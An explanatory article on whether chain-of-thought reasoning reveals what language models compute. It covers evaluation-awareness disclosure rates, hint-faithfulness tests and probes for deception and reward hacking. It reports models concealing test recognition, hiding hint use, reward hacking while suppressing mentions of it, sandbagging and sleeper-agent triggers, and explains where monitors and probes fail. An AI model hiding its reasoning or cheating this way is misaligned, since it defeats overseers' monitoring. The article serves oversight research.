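# Using interpretability tools to tell honest from concealed reasoning in language models

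## What could a change in a model's visible reasoning mean?

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text for signs of cheating, deception or harmful plans, usually with the help of a second model. If the signs become less frequent, the model itself may have changed, or it may only be writing differently. Researchers have therefore begun to check the chain of thought using interpretability, the study of the computation inside a model while it writes.

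Early in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent three working days testing a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic. The testers gave it simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They found none. They also counted how often the model remarked, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and separately asked it to tell tests from real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives the results alongside those for two older models.

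| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the evaluation out of a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 is good at telling tests from real use but "is not consistently forthright about this awareness". The top row alone would suggest that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is under test) nearly vanished between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the other rows are evidence against this.

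### What the model computes and what it writes

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a chain of thought. A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps helps the model here, because it can refer back to the 13 when it adds the sides.

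A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list at each position, combines it with information from earlier positions and adds the result back in. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) write the activation at token i and layer ℓ for prompt x as a<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>i</sup>(x). After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

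Only the chosen tokens are visible, but other information in the activations can affect later tokens without appearing in the text. Barez and colleagues describe silent corrections, where a model makes an error and then fixes it without saying so. In one example, a model miscalculates a hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, when adding it to the other sides. The correct value must have come from somewhere other than the written step.

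Outsiders often see less than the full text of a model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: activations, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation in the user interface. A summary can drop hedges and reversals, making the reasoning look more coherent, so a provider can produce a cleaner text just by changing its summariser. Missing access can also affect what testers record. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no mentions of testing by OpenAI's GPT-5, but the testers could not read that model's reasoning.

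### Legibility, faithfulness, monitorability, honesty

People who call a chain of thought "transparent" may mean any of these four things, and a text can have one without the others.

Legibility is the easiest to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade, from 0 to 4, how well a person could read and follow the reasoning. It also graded coverage, which is how fully the text included the steps a person would need to reach the same output. Five models scored between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum on legibility, and between 95% and 99% on coverage. The study graded only correct answers to hard problems, because a model needs its written steps to solve them. A model may not need written steps to make a side judgement such as "this looks like a test". High scores on hard mathematics are therefore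 weak evidence that it will write such a judgement down.

Faithfulness concerns the link between a model's written reasoning and its computation. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They set four conditions. The steps must matter, so that negating one would change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps and not on, say, a wrong total planted in the prompt. The explanation must include every important cause. The reasoning should also be sound, although they soften this condition because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. A faithful chain need not list every internal operation. Even so, Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning.

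Whether a behaviour is monitorable depends on the monitor. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable, for a given class of monitors, if such a monitor detects it in new cases better than a simple baseline does. They gave a jury of three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, that model's reasoning and the reference answer. The jury had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Even with the reference answer, it was right on 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case it unanimously approved an analysis that claimed an impossible memory overflow and that a human expert rejected.

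Reasoning can also stay readable while becoming harder to monitor. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) quote Google DeepMind as saying that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", though its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". They also quote OpenAI's report of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

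Honesty means not misleading people. The silent correction from 16 to 13 is unfaithful, but it misleads nobody about the perimeter. A model could also write out a plan to lie to the user and then carry it out, which would make its chain of thought faithful and its answer dishonest. Developers' measures do not always distinguish faithfulness from honesty. Anthropic scores "unfaithful thinking" by asking whether the private reasoning would surprise someone who had seen only the output. Because this compares two texts, a suspicion that appears in neither does not affect the score. A model that stopped writing down its suspicions would therefore do no worse on this measure and might do better.

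### Why a text becomes cleaner

When a worrying kind of remark becomes rarer from one model to the next, the most welcome explanation is that the state behind it has also become rarer. For example, the model may recognise fewer tests or consider cheating less often. Changing the tests can also make the remark rarer, even if the model stays the same. In their earlier case study, Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of testing in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. In its later comparison with Opus 4.6, AISI reported a rate of 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5. The rate also depends on how remarks are counted. In the case study, a second model ran each scenario and could rewind the conversation after a suspicious remark, so the rate depended on whether the researchers counted every branch or only the last. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw early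 checkpoints of Opus 4.6 express so much awareness of being tested that it declined to give a formal assessment. Because a mention rate depends on both the model and the test suite, only comparisons within one suite mean much.

A less welcome explanation is that the state persists but the model no longer discloses it. One way this can happen, according to Davies and Bearman, is that developers penalise certain content in the chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide an intention without giving it up. There is little evidence that this happened to Opus 4.6. Anthropic tried to keep its reinforcement learning from rewarding or penalising the reasoning text, and reports that an error let this text count towards the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, all of them about misuse.

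Even without a penalty for disclosure, a model's reasoning can stop mentioning evaluation while its behavior still depends on it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. These models used Python type hints (optional labels for kinds of data) more often when a coding task looked like a test. The researchers resampled the reasoning until their detector found no mention of evaluation. In their main model, the rate of type hints was still 7.0% higher in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3%.

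The remark may also have had no effect on the model's answer. Souly and colleagues note that models often mention a possible test, carry on with the task and later reason confidently as if the situation were real. If such remarks don't affect the answer, a model that stops making them has changed little besides its style. Experiments have given conflicting results. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite one study in which adding or deleting evaluation-aware reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Researchers probably have to check case by case whether a remark affected the answer.

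An increase in remarks is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a model behaves worse or that it reports more of what was there all along. A developer who treats every additional admission as a failure could therefore end up penalising candour. Heidari and colleagues followed the open model Olmo3-32B through its training and found that the share of outputs with any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Over the same stages, a simple classifier on the activations became no better at separating test prompts from ordinary ones. The reasoning version may just have had more room for remarks, and the classifier's accuracy does not measure how often the model recognises a test. Still, the rise in mentions is poor evidence of a rise in recognition.

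### Separating the state from its disclosure

A little arithmetic keeps these explanations apart. Let s be the share of interactions in which the state is present, and d the disclosure rate, the share of those interactions in which the text mentions it. Leaving false mentions aside, the mention rate m is

m = s × d.

AISI's figures give m for both Opus models. If the rate at which each model recognised a single interaction as a test stands in for s, then d follows by division:

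- Opus 4.5: 11.0 / 12.5 = 88%
- Opus 4.6: 2.3 / 45.5 = 5%

On this reading, recognition more than tripled while disclosure fell sharply. But the 2.3% figure alone is also consistent with very different explanations. If Opus 4.6 had kept its predecessor's disclosure rate of 88%, it would have recognised only 2.6% of the tests. If it had kept the recognition rate of 12.5%, it would have disclosed 18% of the cases it recognised. Nothing in the text favours any of these explanations over the others.

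False mentions make the result even less certain. If a model raises the possibility of a test at rate f when the state is absent, the full equation is m = s × d + (1 − s) × f. With f at only 5%, the calculated disclosure rate for Opus 4.5 drops from 88% to 53%.

The larger weakness is the stand-in for s. In AISI's published method, which Souly and colleagues call post-hoc questioning, the tester loads a finished interaction into the model's context and asks whether it came from an evaluation. The question may introduce an idea that never came up during the task. The model also sees the whole interaction at once, including clues that arrived only at the end. Its reply is also text, and can be as incomplete or misleading as its visible reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues similarly object that asking in a separate interaction does not reveal what the model recognised in the original one. Anthropic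 also does not report whether the mention rates and the recognition rates came from the same interactions, and if they did not, dividing one by the other mixes two populations.

A model may also be readier to answer "evaluation". Souly and colleagues found that models gave that answer about as often for records of real use as for simulated versions of the same everyday tasks. AISI's pair test gives some idea of how much this matters, because a general readiness to answer "evaluation" cancels out when the model must choose between two conversations. Accuracy on that test rose modestly, from 72% for Opus 4.5 to 80% for Opus 4.6. The standard statistical model of such choices assumes that each interaction leaves a noisy impression of how test-like it is, and that the language model answers "evaluation" when the impression passes a threshold. With the threshold fixed at Opus 4.5's level, the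 gain on pairs would raise recognition of single interactions from 12.5% to about 22%, rather than to 45.5%. This estimate is rough and assumes that both tests used the same sort of material. The correction makes the change smaller but does not reverse it, and Opus 4.6 would still be disclosing about a tenth of what it recognised.

The missing quantity is s, measured during the task without asking the model. Activations are the natural place to look, because they exist whether or not the model writes about them. Donnelly and colleagues use "unverbalised evaluation awareness" for cases where a model internally recognises an evaluation but this does not lead it to write an acknowledgement. A tool that reliably detected such states in each interaction would turn the equation into a measurement, subject to the tool's misses and false alarms. Showing that the state affected the answer would still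 take an experiment on the activations.

Early results show why the reliability of interpretability tools needs to be checked. Heidari and colleagues compared an internal signal of evaluation awareness with what six open-weight models wrote, prompt by prompt, and the rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model. The models may recognise many tests but seldom mention it, or the signal may be a poor measure of recognition, since for most of the models a random direction in the activations correlated with the text about as well. To distinguish these explanations, any tool that reads activations would need to measure accurately how often a model recognises a test, whether or not the model mentions it.

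## Why can reading the text not settle it?

Testers can try to measure disclosure without looking inside the model. They plant an influence in the prompt, check from the model's answers that it worked, and then see whether the reasoning mentions it. They count only cases where the influence worked, so s equals 1 and the mention rate is the disclosure rate.

### The hint test

Researchers usually plant a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. They proceed as follows:

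1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Some prompts presented the answer as the product of unauthorised access to a system, which a safety monitor would particularly want to know about. On those prompts, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

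Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that add text to the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 figure. This does not show that R1 became more candid, because Young used more explicit hints and a more generous definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model in the meantime.

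The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three detectors to the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 keyword patterns found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases the keywords missed raised this to 82.6%. The table compares that combined pipeline with the Sonnet judge.

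| What the hint claims | Changed answers | Pipeline | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

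The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet was widest for the professor hint. In 883 cases the pipeline recorded an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened twice. Nearly all these chains mention the professor, but the judges differ on whether the model acknowledges relying on the professor's opinion. A mention may be enough for a monitor looking for anything suspicious, but someone who wants to know why the model chose its answer needs the acknowledgement. The choice of judge also changes how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the twelve under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet.

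Some of the chains that don't mention the hint may not be concealing anything, because a model can change its answer between two runs for unrelated reasons and land on the hinted option by chance. Young's sixth hint adds no text and only moves the target answer to position A. It produced 186 switches to the target in 5,976 attempts, which gives a rough idea of how often chance could produce such a switch. If chance also accounted for 186 of the 650 cases in the table's top row, and none of those chains acknowledged the hint, the disclosure rate among cases where the hint did influence the answer would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

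Even with perfect judging, the result would apply only to influences that a tester can add and remove. A tester can't remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested the way they can delete a sentence about a professor. The rates in the table vary too much between hints for any of them to be a safe estimate of how often a model would disclose such a suspicion.

### Editing the reasoning

Another group of tests changes the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the text influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others. The right triangle from the previous section, with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm, shows how the edits work.

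Truncation means cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer at once. If a model working out a perimeter answers 30 before it has written down the third side, it did not need the rest of the text to reach that answer. This doesn't show whether the rest is accurate, since the model may have worked out the perimeter internally by the same steps and then written them down.

The tester inserts an error by replacing the 13 with 16. An answer of 33 shows that the model used the written number. An answer of 30 is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed and corrected the mistake, or may never have relied on that line.

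Paraphrasing a model's written reasoning changes the words but keeps the meaning. If the model's answer stays the same, the original wording probably carried no information that a reader would miss. If the answer changes, the wording mattered in some way, but models are sensitive to phrasing for many ordinary reasons. Editing the text cannot reveal a consideration that was never written down.

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that such tests can penalise a model for being right. Suppose a tester asks which language people mostly speak in Paris, writes into the model's reasoning that everyone in France speaks Italian, and lets the model finish. The test counts the model as faithful if it answers "Italian", even though the model should know that this is false. Larger models know more answers outright, so they will tend to look less faithful on the same questions.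 Lanham and colleagues suggested this explanation themselves when their larger models scored worse, and they had some evidence for it.

The essay also objects that the tests measure whether the answer depends on the text alone. They can fail an accurate text if the same internal reasoning produced both the text and the answer, and they can pass a misleading text if the answer depends on it in a way a reader would not guess.

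Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combined the two approaches. They gave hints to three small open models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the text had affected some answers even though it left out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. An explanation in words has to compress a computation spread over a whole network, so it will leave something out.

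If the omission is only a matter of compression, they reason, another attempt at the same question may include the hint. They therefore sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions it:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that moved to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference for any of the three models.

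Finding the hint mentioned in at least one of sixteen samples is less reassuring than it sounds, because a monitor normally reads only one chain. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance of at least one mention in sixteen samples, but a monitor reading a single chain would miss the hint 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a chain can carry part of a hint's effect to the answer without mentioning the hint. Anthropic describes what this might look like. A model sees a hint that fish increases cancer risk, writes a long argument that fish does increase cancer risk, and picks fish. The argument may well have helped produce the answer, and if so, the chain would pass an editing test. It would still mislead a reader about why the model was arguing for fish.

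### How training changes the text

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs a grader scores highly. Chen and colleagues hoped that training on hard mathematics and coding problems would make a model rely more on its written reasoning and so disclose more. At first, the disclosure rate rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The disclosure rate then levelled off at 28% and 20%, despite much more training.

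Researchers have also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. This is a simple form of reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answers, so it gave the models no particular reason to hide their use of the hint or to mention it.

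Grading a model's reasoning is riskier than grading only its final output. In experiments OpenAI published in 2025, researchers penalised a model for writing down an intention to cheat. The model stopped writing down such intentions but still cheated in some cases. Researchers later found that the reasoning can also become less revealing when the grader sees only the final output, probably because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output.

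Google has since published figures from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct training pressure on the reasoning text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. Someone counting only those words would have concluded that cheating had more than halved. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the fall.

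The card also gives the share of hacks that went unmentioned, which rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. The disclosure rate d therefore fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If s rose by 26% over the same period, admitted hacks (m = s × d) became only about 10% rarer. Hacking-related words fell much more steeply, so something else must also have contributed. Perhaps the model admitted hacks in blander language, or talked less about hacking when it wasn't hacking. Either way, word counts are a poor measure of disclosure.

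A chain of thought can become a less reliable record of a model's reasoning even when the developer isn't trying to suppress anything. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* notes that training it to be shorter, more readable or more consistent in style could also have this effect. OpenAI has committed not to apply direct pressure to the reasoning of its frontier models.

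Training may also repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its chain of thought. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had degraded on purpose, including some trained under pressure from a monitor. It also improved monitorability in undamaged models. But a chain of thought that lets a monitor predict the output better does not necessarily give the real reasons for it, so a developer who used the method would still need an independent way to check whether the stated reasons are real.

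### The case for trusting the text anyway

The best argument for reading the chain of thought is that a model needs it for long computations. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it must produce a token. To go further, it has to write something down and read it back, which is why *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls the text a bottleneck. If a model writes a row of dots in place of its reasoning, most of the benefit of writing it out disappears, and even special training recovers only part of it. On a task that needs many dependent steps, some trace of the intermediate results has to appear in the text.

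Anthropic accepted much of this in discussing its own results, acknowledging that its quiz questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs. A monitor can be useful without a complete explanation, as long as the incriminating part appears often enough.

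The bottleneck gives less protection the more a model can do without writing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with no written reasoning allowed. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and that length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Three minutes of human work is more than enough for a side judgement such as recognising a test, but too little to plan an elaborate sabotage, so the bottleneck mainly protects against long plans.

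A separate argument is that models cannot hide their reasoning because they have little control over what they write in their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measured this control with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding a certain word. The 13 models OpenAI tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model wrote in its reasoning that it was breaking the instruction, but continued to break it. In one example from the accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to reason about genetics without writing "chromosome". It followed instructions of that kind only 5% of the time.

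Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. In one small open model trained on mathematics, the score fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI concluded that control over the chain of thought was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring for now, and promised to report it for future models.

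One problem with relying on this result is that following an odd style instruction is only a stand-in for concealing a motive. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared several kinds of control with monitorability across twelve models. Models that were better at adding words or changing style were mostly easier to monitor. Only the ability to suppress content was sometimes linked to lower monitorability. An average over all these tasks can therefore hide how well a model suppresses content, and a low score for writing in lower case is little evidence that it suppresses content poorly.

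The other problem is that not all models have low control over their chain of thought. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control, more than any current model. Nobody noticed when it came out because the benchmark did not yet exist.

### What makes monitoring harder

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) tracks two proxies for monitorability over a model's development. One is how well the model performs without a chain of thought, because a model that can do more without writing has less need to reveal its reasoning. The other is the kind of control over reasoning text that OpenAI measured in March.

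Performance without a chain of thought improves as the base model's perplexity falls. A base model is a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token<sub>i</sub> | earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes have the same effect as lower perplexity. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control over the text.

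OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The finding on reinforcement learning also makes the March result, in which more training appeared to reduce control, less reassuring. Both results can be true, since the tenfold drop came from a single small model trained on mathematics. But developers can no longer assume that reinforcement learning will keep control low.

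The link with perplexity is the more troublesome finding because the first stage of training consists of lowering perplexity. Developers can hardly stop improving the base model, though they can choose not to grade the reasoning text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that base models with lower perplexity can later do more without written reasoning, and asks all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

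Tests of recent models agree with the forecast. OpenAI reported a drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable, which AISI has tracked in its pre-release tests, are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI has no promising backup in place and is only now investing more in other methods, which would include reading the model's activations.

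## What can a simple classifier on activations detect?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect one property, such as "this prompt is a test" or "this answer is a lie". Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in an activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Probes use the least compute of any tool for reading activations, and because the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost none. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes for high-stakes conversations that performed about as well as monitors built from whole language models while using up to a million times less compute.

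### Building a probe

Suppose researchers want to detect evaluation awareness. They run the model on test prompts and ordinary prompts, and for each prompt they save the activation at one layer and one token. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two for simplicity. The test prompts produce the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 2), and the ordinary prompts produce (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1).

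The simplest recipe, difference of means, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other:

w = μ<sub>test</sub> − μ<sub>ordinary</sub> = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1)

The result is a direction in the space of activations. The score of a new activation x measures how far it lies along that direction:

s(x) = w · x = 3x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>

Strictly, the projection is this number divided by the length of w, but dividing does not change the ranking. The three test prompts score 13, 18 and 11, and the ordinary prompts score 3, 8 and 1.

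Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It models the probability that x came from a test prompt as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

and searches for the weights w and the constant b that minimise −Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))], where y is 1 for a test prompt and 0 for an ordinary one. This method takes into account how much each number varies within a group, so it can give a noisy number little weight even if the group averages differ. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, though, it can separate almost any two groups, so a probe's score on its own training data means little.

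The next step is therefore to try the probe on new prompts. Here are six, scored with the difference-of-means direction:

| New prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Test | (4, 2) | 14 |
| Test | (3, 3) | 12 |
| Test | (2, 1) | 7 |
| Ordinary | (2, 3) | 9 |
| Ordinary | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Ordinary | (0, 2) | 2 |

The AUC is the chance that a random test prompt scores above a random ordinary one. Of the nine possible pairs, only one is in the wrong order (the test prompt scores 7 and the ordinary one 9), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A monitor also needs a threshold above which it flags a prompt. Researchers usually set it by deciding what share of ordinary prompts they can tolerate flagging, which is the false positive rate. If they tolerate no false alarms here, the threshold is 9 and the probe catches two of the three test prompts, a sensitivity of 67%.

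A probe with a high AUC can still miss many cases at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers commonly get their labels from contrasting prompts, such as the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to lie, or test-like prompts paired with deployment-like ones. The other common source is text that states the property outright, such as a chain of thought that contains "this looks like a test", or a scripted "yes" to a question about the model's own conduct. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* used just one pair of this kind, taking the difference between the activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The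 resulting probes predicted when models with a planted trigger would misbehave, with AUCs above 99%, although the training pair contained no information about the trigger.

Text that states a property also uses different vocabulary from other text, and a probe can score well by detecting that vocabulary. Such a probe detects talk about tests, which an ordinary text monitor can already do. If the model stops writing about tests, the probe's score may drop even if the model recognises as many tests as before. The probe would then be tracking m, the mention rate, in the equation m = s × d, when the researcher needs s.

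*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests how much probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias depend on text that gives the behaviour away. When the researchers filtered out such text, including system prompts and written reasoning, the AUC fell by 8 to 38 points. They also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On those models, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. The bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74.

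The probe in *AgentDecept* scored transcripts of Google's Gemini using activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those transcripts. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal state, so its AUC of 0.979 must reflect what Gemini wrote and did.

Contrasting prompts avoid this problem only if the contrast isolates the right property. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. One probe was trained on true statements placed after honest or dishonest instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUC of 0.862 when the true answers came from a normal assistant and the false ones from the character. When the model gave both kinds of answer under the character's prompt, the AUC fell to 0.438, which is worse than guessing.

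A further test suggests why. The model was told to put its answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The same probe scored 0.170, which means it usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. It had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed the instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included examples where the instructions required a false answer. It scored at least 0.976 on both versions of the character test and 1.000 on the brackets test. The brackets result is unsurprising, since they had designed the training data to remove this confusion.

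A probe trained on well-chosen pairs of contrasting prompts can also detect evaluation awareness that the model does not mention. Montoya and colleagues trained probes on pairs of test-like and deployment-like prompts unrelated to coding, then applied them to their coding models' responses after resampling had removed every detected mention of evaluation. The probes reached an AUC of 0.81 in the main model and 0.71 in the smaller one. These scores are too low for judging individual responses, but words about testing cannot explain them.

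Labels can also come from what a model did. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, using prompts that encouraged shortcuts. A judge model inspected most of the finished files for deleted tests, hard-coded outputs and similar tricks, and simple rules labelled the rest. Failed tricks counted too, because an agent that deletes one test and then fails another has still tried to cheat. It compared honest and cheating attempts at the same problem, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising problems that invite cheating. Probes on the activations, combined with simple features of the final files, reached an average AUC of 0.997.

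These labels do not depend on the model describing its own conduct. But if the cheating is visible in the code, the probe may be detecting the code. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe that detected almost perfectly when a model cheated by copying a value from the prompt, but a simple pattern search on the output worked just as well. To show that a probe adds something, researchers have to compare it with a good reader of the same text, as Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues did by giving the chains of thought to GPT-5.2.

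### Deception probes

Much of this work builds on a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using honest and dishonest instructions, role-played scenes where a character has a reason to lie, and the single question "Are you being deceptive?". They tested the probes in quite different situations, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text.

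According to von Klinski and colleagues, the researchers treated "yes, I am being deceptive" as the honest end of the single-question probe's scale because that worked better. This may be because admitting to deception is itself honest. Whatever the reason, the direction for a statement about deception differed from the one for deceiving.

Apollo's probe trained on role-played scenes did fairly well in the character test that von Klinski and colleagues ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUC was 0.941, or 0.819 when both kinds of answer were given under the character's prompt. Results elsewhere were weaker. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested a probe on Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model that often gives false answers on politically sensitive subjects. The probe flagged 85.7% of the untruthful answers, but also 43.0% of the truthful ones. *Probe Generalization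 as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on Apollo's role-played scenes using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and obtained AUCs of 0.706 for reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging. A deception probe that works well in one setting therefore needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it in another.

### Cheating beneath clean reasoning

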